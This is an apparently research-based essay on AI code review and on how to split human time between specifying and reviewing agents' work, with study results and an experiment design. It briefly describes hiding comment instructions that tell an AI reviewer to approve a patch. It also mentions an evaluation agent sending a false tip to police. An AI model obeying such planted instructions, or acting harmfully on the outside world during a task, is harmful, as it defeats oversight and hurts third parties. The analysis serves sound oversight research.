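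The operator learned to test the checks by recreating a known failure and confirming that the check failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said. The same approach works for other properties that a reviewer can't see directly. Restoring a backup shows whether it is usable, and a report that lists how many checks should have run shows when some are missing. These tests require less knowledge of code than reading a patch does, but somebody has to think of them.

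Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security requirements and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This shows which risks had a check but gives little evidence of whether each check worked. The case involves one operator and one platform, with no comparison project, so it can't show whether this way of working let fewer failures through than another would have.

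The operator could at least try each change before it took effect. When an agent acts directly on the outside world, a failure may happen before anyone can review the work. For example, if the subscription company lets an agent answer customers' emails, the agent could promise a $120 refund to a customer who should get $30.

Even a careful reviewer who read the agent's record an hour later could not have prevented the false tip. A prompt review could still have shortened the time in which the police might have acted on it, so for work like this the speed of review matters as well as the share of failures it catches. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which stops agents in those evaluations from sending such a message.

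## AI reviewers and the standard they check against

Patches don't have to wait in a queue for an AI reviewer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three current Claude models reviewed patches, and a typical review took less than a minute. The average cost per review ranged from a fifth of a cent to 12 cents, depending on the model and its settings. A developer could hand every refund patch to such a reviewer and spend all 20 minutes on the specification. Whether that leaves fewer undetected failures depends on how often the reviewer accepts wrong work and on the standard it checks the work against.

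### The case for ending human review

Monperrus makes the fullest argument for taking people out of routine review. Teams review code to find defects, keep a common style, spread knowledge and stay aware of one another's changes. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve each of these goals more cheaply, since they can read the whole program with its tests and history, run it, and fix the problems they find. He considers mandatory human review of agents' code a dead end, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, and the review queue grows as agents write faster. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus concludes that for routine changes it is already not worth the time.

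Monperrus relies on earlier research rather than a new study. The claim that people miss subtle errors has good support, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved only 39% of the silent faults in an agent's work. The claim that human review turns into a formality has less support. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones.

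That trend depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who invoked the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The same choice may explain why Amplifying, a few months later, found no human reviewer on record for 44% of agent-written changes.

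Monperrus cites SWE-bench, where the best agents resolve more than 80% of tasks, as evidence of capability. That score measures how often patches pass the benchmark's tests. Shen and colleagues report that 18.6% of the patches that passed the benchmark's Verified version fail a stricter set of tests, so some of the apparent successes may be undetected failures.

Monperrus keeps human oversight for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to." The refund patch is one of these changes until the developer writes down the unused-months rule. But a team can't easily pick out such changes for human review, because a patch doesn't show that it depends on an unwritten rule.

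### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but after running the stricter tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. There were 810 reviews in total. Each reviewer had the original problem report and the whole program, and could write and run its own tests. It was instructed to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

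| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
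| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. More effort helped all three models. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had caught at low effort. Most of that gain came between low and medium effort.

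The researchers preregistered only the Opus part, publicly filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before the first review. They chose the hypotheses for the other two models after seeing the data. They also changed 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews were in, and Shen ruled on each change. With the original labels, Opus accepted 55% of the wrong patches at both medium and high effort. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review code before a developer can upload it, but the conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does little to promote the tool.

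The stricter tests reject about 17 of every 100 Django patches that pass the benchmark. At these rates, Opus at high effort would let through about eight of those 17 and reject about five correct patches. That is good value for 12 cents a patch, but it still leaves many faulty patches for another check to find.

Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, but in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. Someone who reads the comments on accepted patches could catch some of these failures. The reviewers accepted other patches with little checking. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning first, and six of them were wrong.

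### Missed faults and missing requirements

A reviewer that describes a defect but still passes the patch may have judged, perhaps correctly, that nobody asked for the missing behaviour. The stricter tests come from the official fix, which Django's maintainers adopted, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the problem report may not require what the failing test checks.

Suppose a report says only that customers should get a refund when they cancel, and the official fix refunds the unused months. A test built from that fix requires a refund of $30 in month nine, so it rejects a patch that refunds $120. Had the report mentioned unused months, the reviewer would have missed a departure from it. If the report didn't mention them but the maintainers wanted that rule, the failure is a specification gap, and the reviewer had nothing to compare the patch with. If the maintainers would have accepted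 either amount, there is no failure. The test gives the same result in all three cases, and only the maintainers could tell them apart.

A Claude Opus 5.5 model sorted the patches after the main results were known, and no person checked its judgements. It found that the report required the tested behaviour for 6 patches, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test, because the researchers had found their faults by comparing them with the official fix.

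At high effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 patches where the report required the behaviour, 7 of the 14 where this was unclear, and 17 of the 32 where the report didn't require it. This fits the idea that AI reviewers find departures more easily than gaps, but six patches are very few. Excluding the 32 patches, Opus accepted 8 of the remaining 23 (35%) at high effort and 13 at low effort, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. The 45% is therefore probably too high as a rate of missed departures. It could still be a fair estimate of how many failures escape review, because a requester who wanted the behaviour suffers the failure even if the report didn't state it.

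A reviewer can also compare a patch with a fix it remembers. On 38 of 67 problems, Opus could reproduce, from the problem report alone, every line of the official fix that wasn't already in the report, presumably because it had seen the fixes in training. Yet at high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches on problems whose fix it fully recalled, compared with 31% on those it recalled in part. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may accept patches that resemble the remembered fix instead of checking them against the report. Another possible explanation is that the fully recalled problems are harder to review.

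### Conventions that nobody wrote down

In the first of Zietsman's planted-bug experiments, Claude reviewed five functions with no written rule to check them against. The functions contained textbook bugs that look wrong to anyone who has read enough code, such as a leap-year calculation that ignores the century rule. Claude found every bug in all five attempts.

The later experiments used code that is wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade, such as the interest-rate method that Claude missed after Zietsman removed the comments stating the rule. In the third experiment, four AI reviewers each examined five such functions five times.

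| Rule the function broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| When a "gas day" starts in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
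| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No model found the medical fault, which broke a published rule that codes for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. The fuel function had swapped the reserves for the two kinds of aircraft, and in all five attempts Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the code. Amazon Q found the bug in the gas-day function in only two of five attempts, so AI review isn't always "deterministic", the word Monperrus uses for it. Amazon Q had found that bug every time before Zietsman removed an unused line that happened to give a hint.

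Zietsman's executable scenarios caught all of these bugs, partly because each scenario targeted a known fault. The result still shows that a fault no reviewer can see becomes easy to detect once somebody states the rule it breaks.

The refund policy is more obscure than any of these conventions. The medical rule appears in published guidelines, but the unused-months rule exists only in the developer's head or in a company document. Zietsman notes that no public experiment can test this case, because publishing the rule would make it no longer private.

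### Reviewers with a written requirement

AI reviewers are very reliable when they check short programs against complete requirements. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models from six companies judge 1,036 short Python and Java programs against their written requirements. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs. They also rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, but many of those contained real bugs, and the false rejection rate was 3.7% after the labels were corrected. When the models also had to explain each fault and propose a repair, they accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones.

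This is far better than earlier results. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that AI reviewers rejected many correct programs. By Farrag's calculation, the average rejection rate across their models and benchmarks rose from 42% to 61% when the reviewers were also asked to explain and repair. Some of those rejections were probably justified, because the released tests for one benchmark defined their checks but never ran them. Under the original scoring, Farrag's newer models had rejection rates of 15% and 20%, so better models account for much of the improvement.

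The difference between 1% in this experiment and at least 45% in Shen and colleagues' is too large to attribute to the written requirement alone. The faults in Farrag's experiment were in single functions, while Shen and colleagues used patches to a large program and chose only patches that had already passed one set of tests. Neither study gave the same reviewer the same work with and without the requirement.

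Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared how many errors AI reviewers found with and without the original request. The reviewers checked 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had produced, each with five planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 38% of the errors with the request and 40% without. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25% and 29%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 20% and 24%.

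The request may have made no difference because reviewers did not need it to spot many of the planted errors. Two of the five kinds were wrong facts and internal contradictions. In the earlier experiment on design documents, extra context also did not help reviewers find defects visible in the document itself. Song's figures depend on a program that matched comments to errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

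Some evidence for giving AI reviewers a specification measures how often developers adopt their suggestions, not how many failures they detect. *SGCR* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that works from rules written by people, including coding standards, security requirements and business rules. According to Zietsman, developers at a company using it adopted its suggestions 90.9% more often than those of an ordinary AI reviewer. A rise in the adoption rate from 22% to 42% would be about that size.

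A higher adoption rate means developers found more of the comments worth acting on, which saves them time. It doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed, because a missed fault produces no comment and can't lower the rate. A reviewer could double its adoption rate by dropping its worst suggestions and still miss the double refund.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

If one AI reviewer misses half the wrong patches, a second might catch some of them. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to all agree before a change goes in. How much this helps depends on how often the agents miss the same faults.

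Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss m². Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the probability that both reviewers miss a fault is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, compared with 0.25 if their misses were independent. The second reviewer therefore misses 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 80%, of the faults that the first misses, although it misses only 50% of all faults.

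We can calculate r from the counts in two of the experiments, using a version of the formula that allows the two reviewers to have different miss rates.

| Reviewers | Share each missed | Both would miss if unrelated | Both missed | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 63% and 57% | 36% | 43% | 0.31 |
| Opus 5.5 at medium and Haiku 5.5 at high effort (Shen and colleagues) | 47% and 51% | 24% | 38% | 0.57 |

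The correlation arises partly because some faults are hard for every reviewer to catch. In Shen and colleagues' data, differences between patches explained far more of the variation in catches than differences in model and effort setting did. Missing information also raises the correlation, since no reviewer can check a patch against a missing rule. Some of the 0.57 probably comes from the 32 patches whose reports may not have required the tested behaviour.

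If both of those reviewers had needed to approve a patch, they would have accepted 21 wrong patches, compared with 26 for Opus alone. They would also have rejected between four and six correct patches, up from two.

Using a model from another company as the second reviewer helps somewhat. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 43% of Song's planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer as from using two different models. Adding a third model raised the total only from 57% to 58%.

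The reviewer needs to be the stronger model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a solution. A reviewer then read it alongside the full problem statement and returned a final version without running any code. Hidden tests scored that version.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
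|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had been correct. When Claude reviewed its own, it repaired 3 and broke 3. But GPT-5.5 raised its own score by 13 points by reviewing its own work, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Zietsman argues that self-review is circular without an outside standard, but here the problem statement supplied one.

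A reviewer that can rewrite code, rather than only accept or reject it, may replace a correct program with a broken one. In Farrag's experiment, when models wrongly rejected a correct program, 29% of their proposed repairs failed the tests or didn't run. Running the tests on both versions before replacing the original would prevent many of these bad replacements.

### What people still catch

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are hard for AI reviewers to check because no test can show whether a rule is right. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In 139 of them, an AI had written the instructions and both a person and an AI had reviewed the change. In 109 of these, the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a person raised.

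A single missed concern is enough to count towards that figure, and the researchers don't report how often people missed something the AI had found. About 25% of people's comments concerned something missing from the file, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers' comments. For spelling and layout, the shares were 3% and 19%. People also asked whether a rule should exist at all. One person wrote, "I don't think this does anything useful, it just lists dependencies."

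The AI reviewers in those projects may have had no instructions to look for such problems. Yang and colleagues therefore gave 446 of the pull requests, with the full repositories, to Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Each agent raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised, and together they raised 6.9%. The test didn't count other valid concerns the agents raised, so it doesn't measure their overall usefulness. Other benchmarks report much higher shares on ordinary code, from 20–32% in one to 73–77% in another.

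An instruction file is a specification, so reviewing it means comparing it with what the team wants, and the repository contains only part of that. The best AI reviewer raised five of 98 concerns that a rule was unwarranted. AI reviewers are therefore a weak check on a specification, and human time spent reviewing one is hard to replace.

People also learn about a program by reviewing it. In writing analysed by Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners worry that developers will stop building this understanding. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations for every change, but admits that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. No experiment has measured how losing this understanding affects the number of escaped failures. The effect could appear slowly, for example when nobody at the subscription company remembers that an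 old part of the billing program resends unanswered requests.

Somebody who submits a patch can also attack an AI reviewer in a way that wouldn't work on a human, by hiding instructions in a comment that tell the AI to approve the patch. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this. To the objection that agents can't judge a program's overall design or its ethical effects, Monperrus answers that this work belongs in design documents, requirements and monitoring after release. Much of the human judgement would then happen before the code is written.

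Yang and colleagues propose dividing review in a similar way. The AI would fix broken links and formatting itself, but ask a maintainer whether a rule is needed, attaching the relevant history. For the refund patch, it would ask the developer whether a customer who leaves in month nine should get $120, which the developer could answer in a few seconds.

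## Measuring where human effort most reduces undetected failures

No published study appears to have given people equal time to specify an agent's work or to review it, then counted the failures that went undetected. The nearest comparison predates coding agents. *Closing the Defect Reduction Gap between Software Inspection and Test-Driven Development* (Wilkerson, 2008) describes an experiment in which four groups of computer science students wrote the same program using test-driven development, code inspection, both or neither. Inspection reduced defects more than test-driven development did, but it also cost more. Test-driven development did no better than ordinary programming, according to the later journal article reviewed in *Comparing the Defect Reduction Benefits of Code Inspection and Test-Driven Development* (Wilson, 2011). Because the costs differed, the experiment can't show which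 method removed more defects per hour.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a recent study in which five reviewers each looked for faults in two AI-written banking programs without running them. For one program they had a specification with 20 rules, such as that a transfer must never create or destroy money. For the other they had only a list of the program's operations. They found 52.5% of the known faults with the specification and 51.8% without it, but reviewing with the specification took 48 minutes instead of 27. Ninety reviews by AI models also showed almost no difference in the faults found (37.6% against 37.7%).

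These results count against the earlier worked example's assumption that a written standard raises the catch rate. But there were only five reviewers, and an experienced developer already knows that a bank shouldn't create money. A specification should help more with rules a reviewer couldn't guess, such as the unused-months rule.

Other studies vary the timing or division of effort without measuring human minutes. *SPOQ* (2026) added human help at both planning and validation, so its results don't separate their effects. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) divided a fixed budget of 10,000 machine tokens. Agents solved 12 of 15 hard programming tasks when writing and reviewing each got 40% of the tokens, but only one when reviewing got 80%. That result doesn't carry over to human review, because a human reviewer takes no tokens away from the agent that writes the code.

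*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested the effect of giving an agent missing information at different points in a run. Information about the goal helped only in the first 10% of the run, while information about the inputs still helped about halfway through. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, an agent drifts further from the human's intention the longer it works alone, and later checks take more effort because there is more to read. In the best schedule, the gaps between checks stay the same or grow as the job goes on. The model fixes the number of checks rather than the time spent on them. Each check both corrects past work and guides what follows, so the model doesn't separate review from specification.

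### An experiment with equal human time

The missing experiment would use real tasks from requesters' own projects. For the refund feature, the requester would write the usual two-line request. A researcher would then use concrete cases, such as a customer who leaves in month nine, to ask about everything else the requester wants, and would also ask how much harm each failure would do. The researcher would seal the answers so that neither the agent nor any other reviewer could see them.

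A computer would then assign each task at random to one of four arms:

- No human effort: the agent works from the short request, and its result counts as accepted.
- All upstream: the requester spends 20 minutes on requirements, tests or the agent's plan, and accepts the result if it passes any tests they wrote.
- All review: the agent works from the short request, and the requester spends 20 minutes checking the result and sending it back for repair.
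- Even split: the requester spends ten minutes on each.

The first arm estimates how many failures would occur without human effort, which is nₖ in the formula for escaped failures. The other three show the effect of spending the same 20 minutes of human effort in different places.

Answering the researcher's questions is itself a kind of advance work. Everyone does it, so the comparison stays fair, but people in the review group will know what they want better than reviewers usually do. The researchers could estimate this effect by postponing the interview until after acceptance for a random tenth of the tasks, although seeing the work may have changed what some requesters want by then.

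Software should log the minutes when the person is active, leaving out time spent waiting for the agent. The plan-review times that Felder and colleagues report include the agents' revision time, so they don't show how much more human time Waypoint took.

The agent's computing budget should also be the same in every arm. In the InfoQ article, a weak model passed 45% of the checks on a banking program when it wrote a specification and then coded from it in a fresh step, compared with 23.8% when it did both in one step. But the better method also ran the model twice. On simpler tasks, strong models scored 59% when they wrote code directly, 92% when they wrote a specification first and 95% when they just reasoned first. If the arm where people specify the work in advance also gets more machine reasoning, researchers could wrongly credit the improvement to the human effort.

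After acceptance, researchers would run held-out tests built from the sealed record. Requesters would then judge behaviour the tests don't cover. Because requesters know which arm their own task was in, those on the same team should judge one another's results, seeing the record but not the arm. When they can't agree, the original requester could rule on a case described on its own, such as "a customer who leaves in month nine gets $120". Mixing in cases from extra agent runs would hide which ones came from the accepted work.

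Some faults appear only when somebody else changes the code. Borg (2025) describes a two-phase experiment with 151 people that could serve as a model for measuring such faults. In the first phase, participants added a feature with or without AI assistance. In the second, new participants built on the results without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in speed or code quality between those who built on AI-assisted code and those who built on unassisted code.

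The main measure is the number of escaped failures, broken down by class and weighted by harm. A study arm that rejects everything lets no failures escape, so researchers also need to count false rejections and tasks that end with usable work. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) similarly points out that AI reviewers can become more precise by dropping doubtful findings, including real ones. Researchers should also measure rework, counting both the minutes spent repairing accepted work and any correct code that a repair breaks.

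The researchers should register the counts and the analysis before they start. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that rerunning an agent takes so few resources that researchers can try many versions of an experiment and report only the one that worked.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

Suppose 20% of tasks in one arm end with an escaped failure and 14% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

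n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86] / (0.20 − 0.14)² ≈ 611 tasks

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Four arms need 2,444 tasks, and the three arms with human effort use about 611 hours of supervision, not counting interviews or judging. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 usable jobs with silent faults. Testing three pairs of arms instead of one, with the usual correction for multiple comparisons, raises the requirement to about 815 tasks per arm.

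| Tasks with an escaped failure | Tasks needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% against 10% | 196 |
| 20% against 14% | 611 |
| 20% against 17% | 2,626 |
| 1% against 0.5% | 4,670 |

The last row shows why an experiment of this size can't settle the question for rare, severe failures, even if one arm halves them.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but one person's tasks tend to turn out alike. A careful developer may let nothing through in ten tasks, while a hurried one misses something in most of them. If a person's results were always identical, ten tasks would provide no more information than one. In general, if each person does m tasks in the same arm and their results have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

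1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person does ten tasks and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 1,160 tasks from 116 people. Having each person work in every arm removes some of the effect of differences between people. But someone who spent Monday writing requirements may review differently on Tuesday, which would make the difference between arms harder to measure.

Kwon's study compared ways of running AI reviewers on eight pieces of code with planted defects, three times each. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating the runs as independent makes this difference look significant (p = 0.017), but repeated runs on the same code usually agreed. The first method did better on five pieces of code and tied on three. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would favor the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Kwon concludes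 that the study needed 12 to 25 pieces of code rather than more runs on the same eight.

### Estimating what nobody found

Held-out tests and judges will also miss some failures. Two people who check the same work independently can provide an estimate of how many are left. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second person found half of the first person's faults. If that person finds half of all faults, the 10 they found imply a total of 20:

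12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. This estimate is very imprecise because the counts are small. If they had found 4 faults in common, the estimated total would be 30, and with 8 it would be 15.

The calculation also assumes that the faults one person finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Suppose there are 30 faults. Ten are easy, and each person finds 80% of them. The other 20 are hard, and each person finds 20% of them. On average, each person finds 12 faults and they have 7.2 in common, so the estimate is 12 × 12 / 7.2 = 20. This is ten too low because both people tend to find the easy faults, which increases the overlap. A fault that neither person can recognise, such as a refund that breaks an unwritten rule, has no effect on the estimate.

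Shen and colleagues' data on AI reviewers show how large this error can be. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort caught 29 and Haiku at high effort caught 27, including 22 that both caught. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate of about 36 wrong patches in total. Together the two reviewers caught 34, so the estimate implies that they missed about 2, but they actually missed 21.

The estimate can also be too high. If one person checks the database and the other checks the screens, they will find few of the same faults, even if together they find nearly every fault. When both people independently check the whole work, the estimate is usually best treated as a minimum.

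### Planted faults, altered programs and real faults

Planting faults avoids part of this problem because the researchers know how many faults there are to find. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) planted one fault in the formal specification or code of each of 12 small tasks. The faulty versions still passed the proof tool. AI auditors found 10 of the 12 faults and accepted all 12 clean versions. With so few faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 55% to 95%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take more than 200 faults.

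Planted faults can also show how detection rises with effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking a draft could look up only a limited number of lines. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught about four times as many errors as each later one, because the reviewer was good at guessing where to look first. Nine lookups were enough to check everything, which is rarely possible in ordinary work.

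People who plant faults tend to choose ones they can describe and locate. If those are easier to find than real faults, the detection rate for planted faults will overstate the rate for real ones. A reviewer who finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones seems to have missed 3 of 15 real faults. If the reviewer finds only half of the real faults, there were 24 and 12 were missed.

Planting faults in finished work can test whether a reviewer detects them, but not whether a better specification would have prevented them. An experiment that compares specification with review but scores only planted faults would therefore miss most of the effect of specifying the work in advance.

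Software can automatically introduce thousands of faults into a program with little effort. Most are small local changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They don't represent omissions such as a missing cancellation policy, and some can't be detected because they don't change the program's behaviour. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026) describes a test evaluation that instead put old, repaired bugs back into the program. A good test fails on the version with the bug and passes on the repaired one. These bugs really happened, but somebody had to notice them before they could be repaired, so the sample leaves out the kinds that usually go unnoticed.

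The main result should therefore come from the faults agents actually make, even though nobody knows how many there are. Planted faults are still useful for testing which failures the judges miss. If judges miss half of the escaped failures, rates of 20% and 14% will look like 10% and 7%, and the experiment will need about 1,350 tasks per arm instead of 611. If judges miss gaps in the specification more often than departures from it, the comparison will favour whichever arm leaves more gaps, which is probably review.

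### How the yardstick can decide the result

Two reasonable sets of tests can give very different results for the same work. *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation* (Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues, 2021) rescored two company experiments, with 17 and 20 programmers, that compared test-first with test-last programming on the same bowling and vehicle tasks that Santos and colleagues used. One test suite relied on its writers' judgement. The other divided the possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then tested each group. Both suites exercised nearly all of the code in a correct program.

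Scores for the same program differed by as much as 60%. The results for one company show the effect on the conclusions.

| Difference in average score, in percentage points | Tests based on judgement | Systematic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test-first compared with test-last | −15.9 | −6.3 |
| Vehicle task compared with bowling task | −24.5 | +21.0 |

The vehicle task seems much harder with one suite and the bowling task with the other, and both differences are statistically significant. The difference between programming methods was more stable. It had the same direction at both companies and was never significant. But at this company it shrank by more than half, a change of nearly ten points, which is larger than the six-point difference the proposed experiment is meant to detect.

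Tests can also favour one arm, as Onagh and Nayebi's held-out tests may have favoured their long template. Benchmark tests can require more than the requester asked for, as with the disputed patches in Shen and colleagues' study. Writing the tests from each requester's sealed record avoids both problems, as long as the test writers don't know which arm each task is in.

Tests may also check too little. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that agents' pull requests that had passed human-written tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the total time for those tasks. These were rough judgements by people other than the original developers, but repair time may be worth measuring as well as failed tests.

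Tasks that are too easy or too hard can hide a difference between methods. In the Waypoint study, every implementation passed the main tests, so those tests couldn't distinguish the two ways of reviewing plans. In Onagh and Nayebi's study, only one of 72 programs passed every test. Counting tasks with any failure would therefore have shown almost no benefit from the long template, even though the template nearly halved the number of failed tests.

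A pilot study could screen out tasks that an unaided agent always or never gets right. The result would then apply only to the remaining tasks, and those might soon be easy for a better model, so the experiment would need repeating with each new generation of agents. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes repeating a study on new data from changing its hypothesis or its analysis. Keeping the hypothesis and analysis fixed would make it easier to tell whether a new result comes from the new agent.

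### Tracing failures to the earliest point

A company can learn from its escaped failures without running an experiment. When a customer receives $80 instead of $40, the developer can trace the failure back through monitoring, testing, review and the requirements to find each point where someone could have stopped it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, an AI model recorded where the fault began, how it spread and which controls could have reached it. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs where people had already marked a decisive mistake, the trace led to an earlier step, often a wrong assumption in the plan. In 72% of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it.

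A task contract fixed at the start could have addressed 67% of the failures, and an independent judge reading the evidence could have addressed 74%. At least 41% could therefore have been addressed by either control. For those failures, the trace can't show which control would have taken less human time. Wang and colleagues point out that these figures are judgements about what might have worked, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. No person checked the AI's records either.

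Tracing a failure to the earliest point where someone could have stopped it is also biased towards specification. Once a failure is known, almost anyone can write the sentence that would have prevented it, but the developer would have had to think of that sentence in advance, among hundreds of others. Teams should record every point where someone could have stopped the failure and estimate how much effort intervening there would have taken across all their tasks, including the many without that fault.

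One mistake can also cause several visible failures. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives the example of a planning error that causes four defects. Counting each defect separately would make that error look four times as common as it was, so a team should count mistakes as well as the defects they cause.

Teams can keep similar records for errors they catch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments with logs of who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. The human noticed 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' logged errors in three experiments, often by judging whether the results made physical sense. The logs leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the human may have noticed a smaller share of all the agents' errors.

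### Introducing a method team by team

A company that wants to move time from review to specification can do so in phases. With 12 teams, for example, it could choose three at random to switch each month. Until the last group switches, it can compare teams using the new method with teams still using the old one. A before-and-after comparison would not separate the effect of the switch from the effect of improvements in the agents, which can be large from one version to the next.

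Random assignment is possible in commercial work. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* reports 88 inspections during live development, with reviewers drawn from 11 experienced developers. The researchers randomly varied how many people inspected the code, whether one or two groups did so, and whether the code's author had to repair defects between the two inspections. They measured detection rate, effort and elapsed time.

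Tasks from one team resemble each other, so the calculation for repeated tasks applies here. With 50 tasks per team, a correlation of only 0.02 between them nearly doubles the required number of tasks. Each task also needs the same follow-up period, such as 90 days after the merge, or the most recent changes will look safest because their failures haven't had time to appear. A team that starts looking harder for failures will report more of them, even if fewer are escaping.

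### Why merge counts, approvals and review time mislead

Teams already record how many changes they merge, how many they approve and how long review takes, but none of these measures counts escaped failures. Merging more changes may just create more opportunities for failures to go undetected. Farrag (2026), a review of 67 sources, cites data in which pull requests nearly doubled while measures of delivery stayed flat.

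Approval is a circular measure of review, because every failure that escapes review is in work that a person or a system accepted. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) labels a change "Good" if engineers accepted it and "Bad" otherwise. These labels may be adequate for studying whether new tests tend to flag doubtful changes, but they would count every undetected failure as good work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging human oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene and how long they take, rather than by whether there is an approval step.

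Reviewers can take more or less time and still find about the same share of faults. The five reviewers in the InfoQ study took 80% longer with a specification and found almost the same share of faults. People using the combined display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no better at catching wrong answers.

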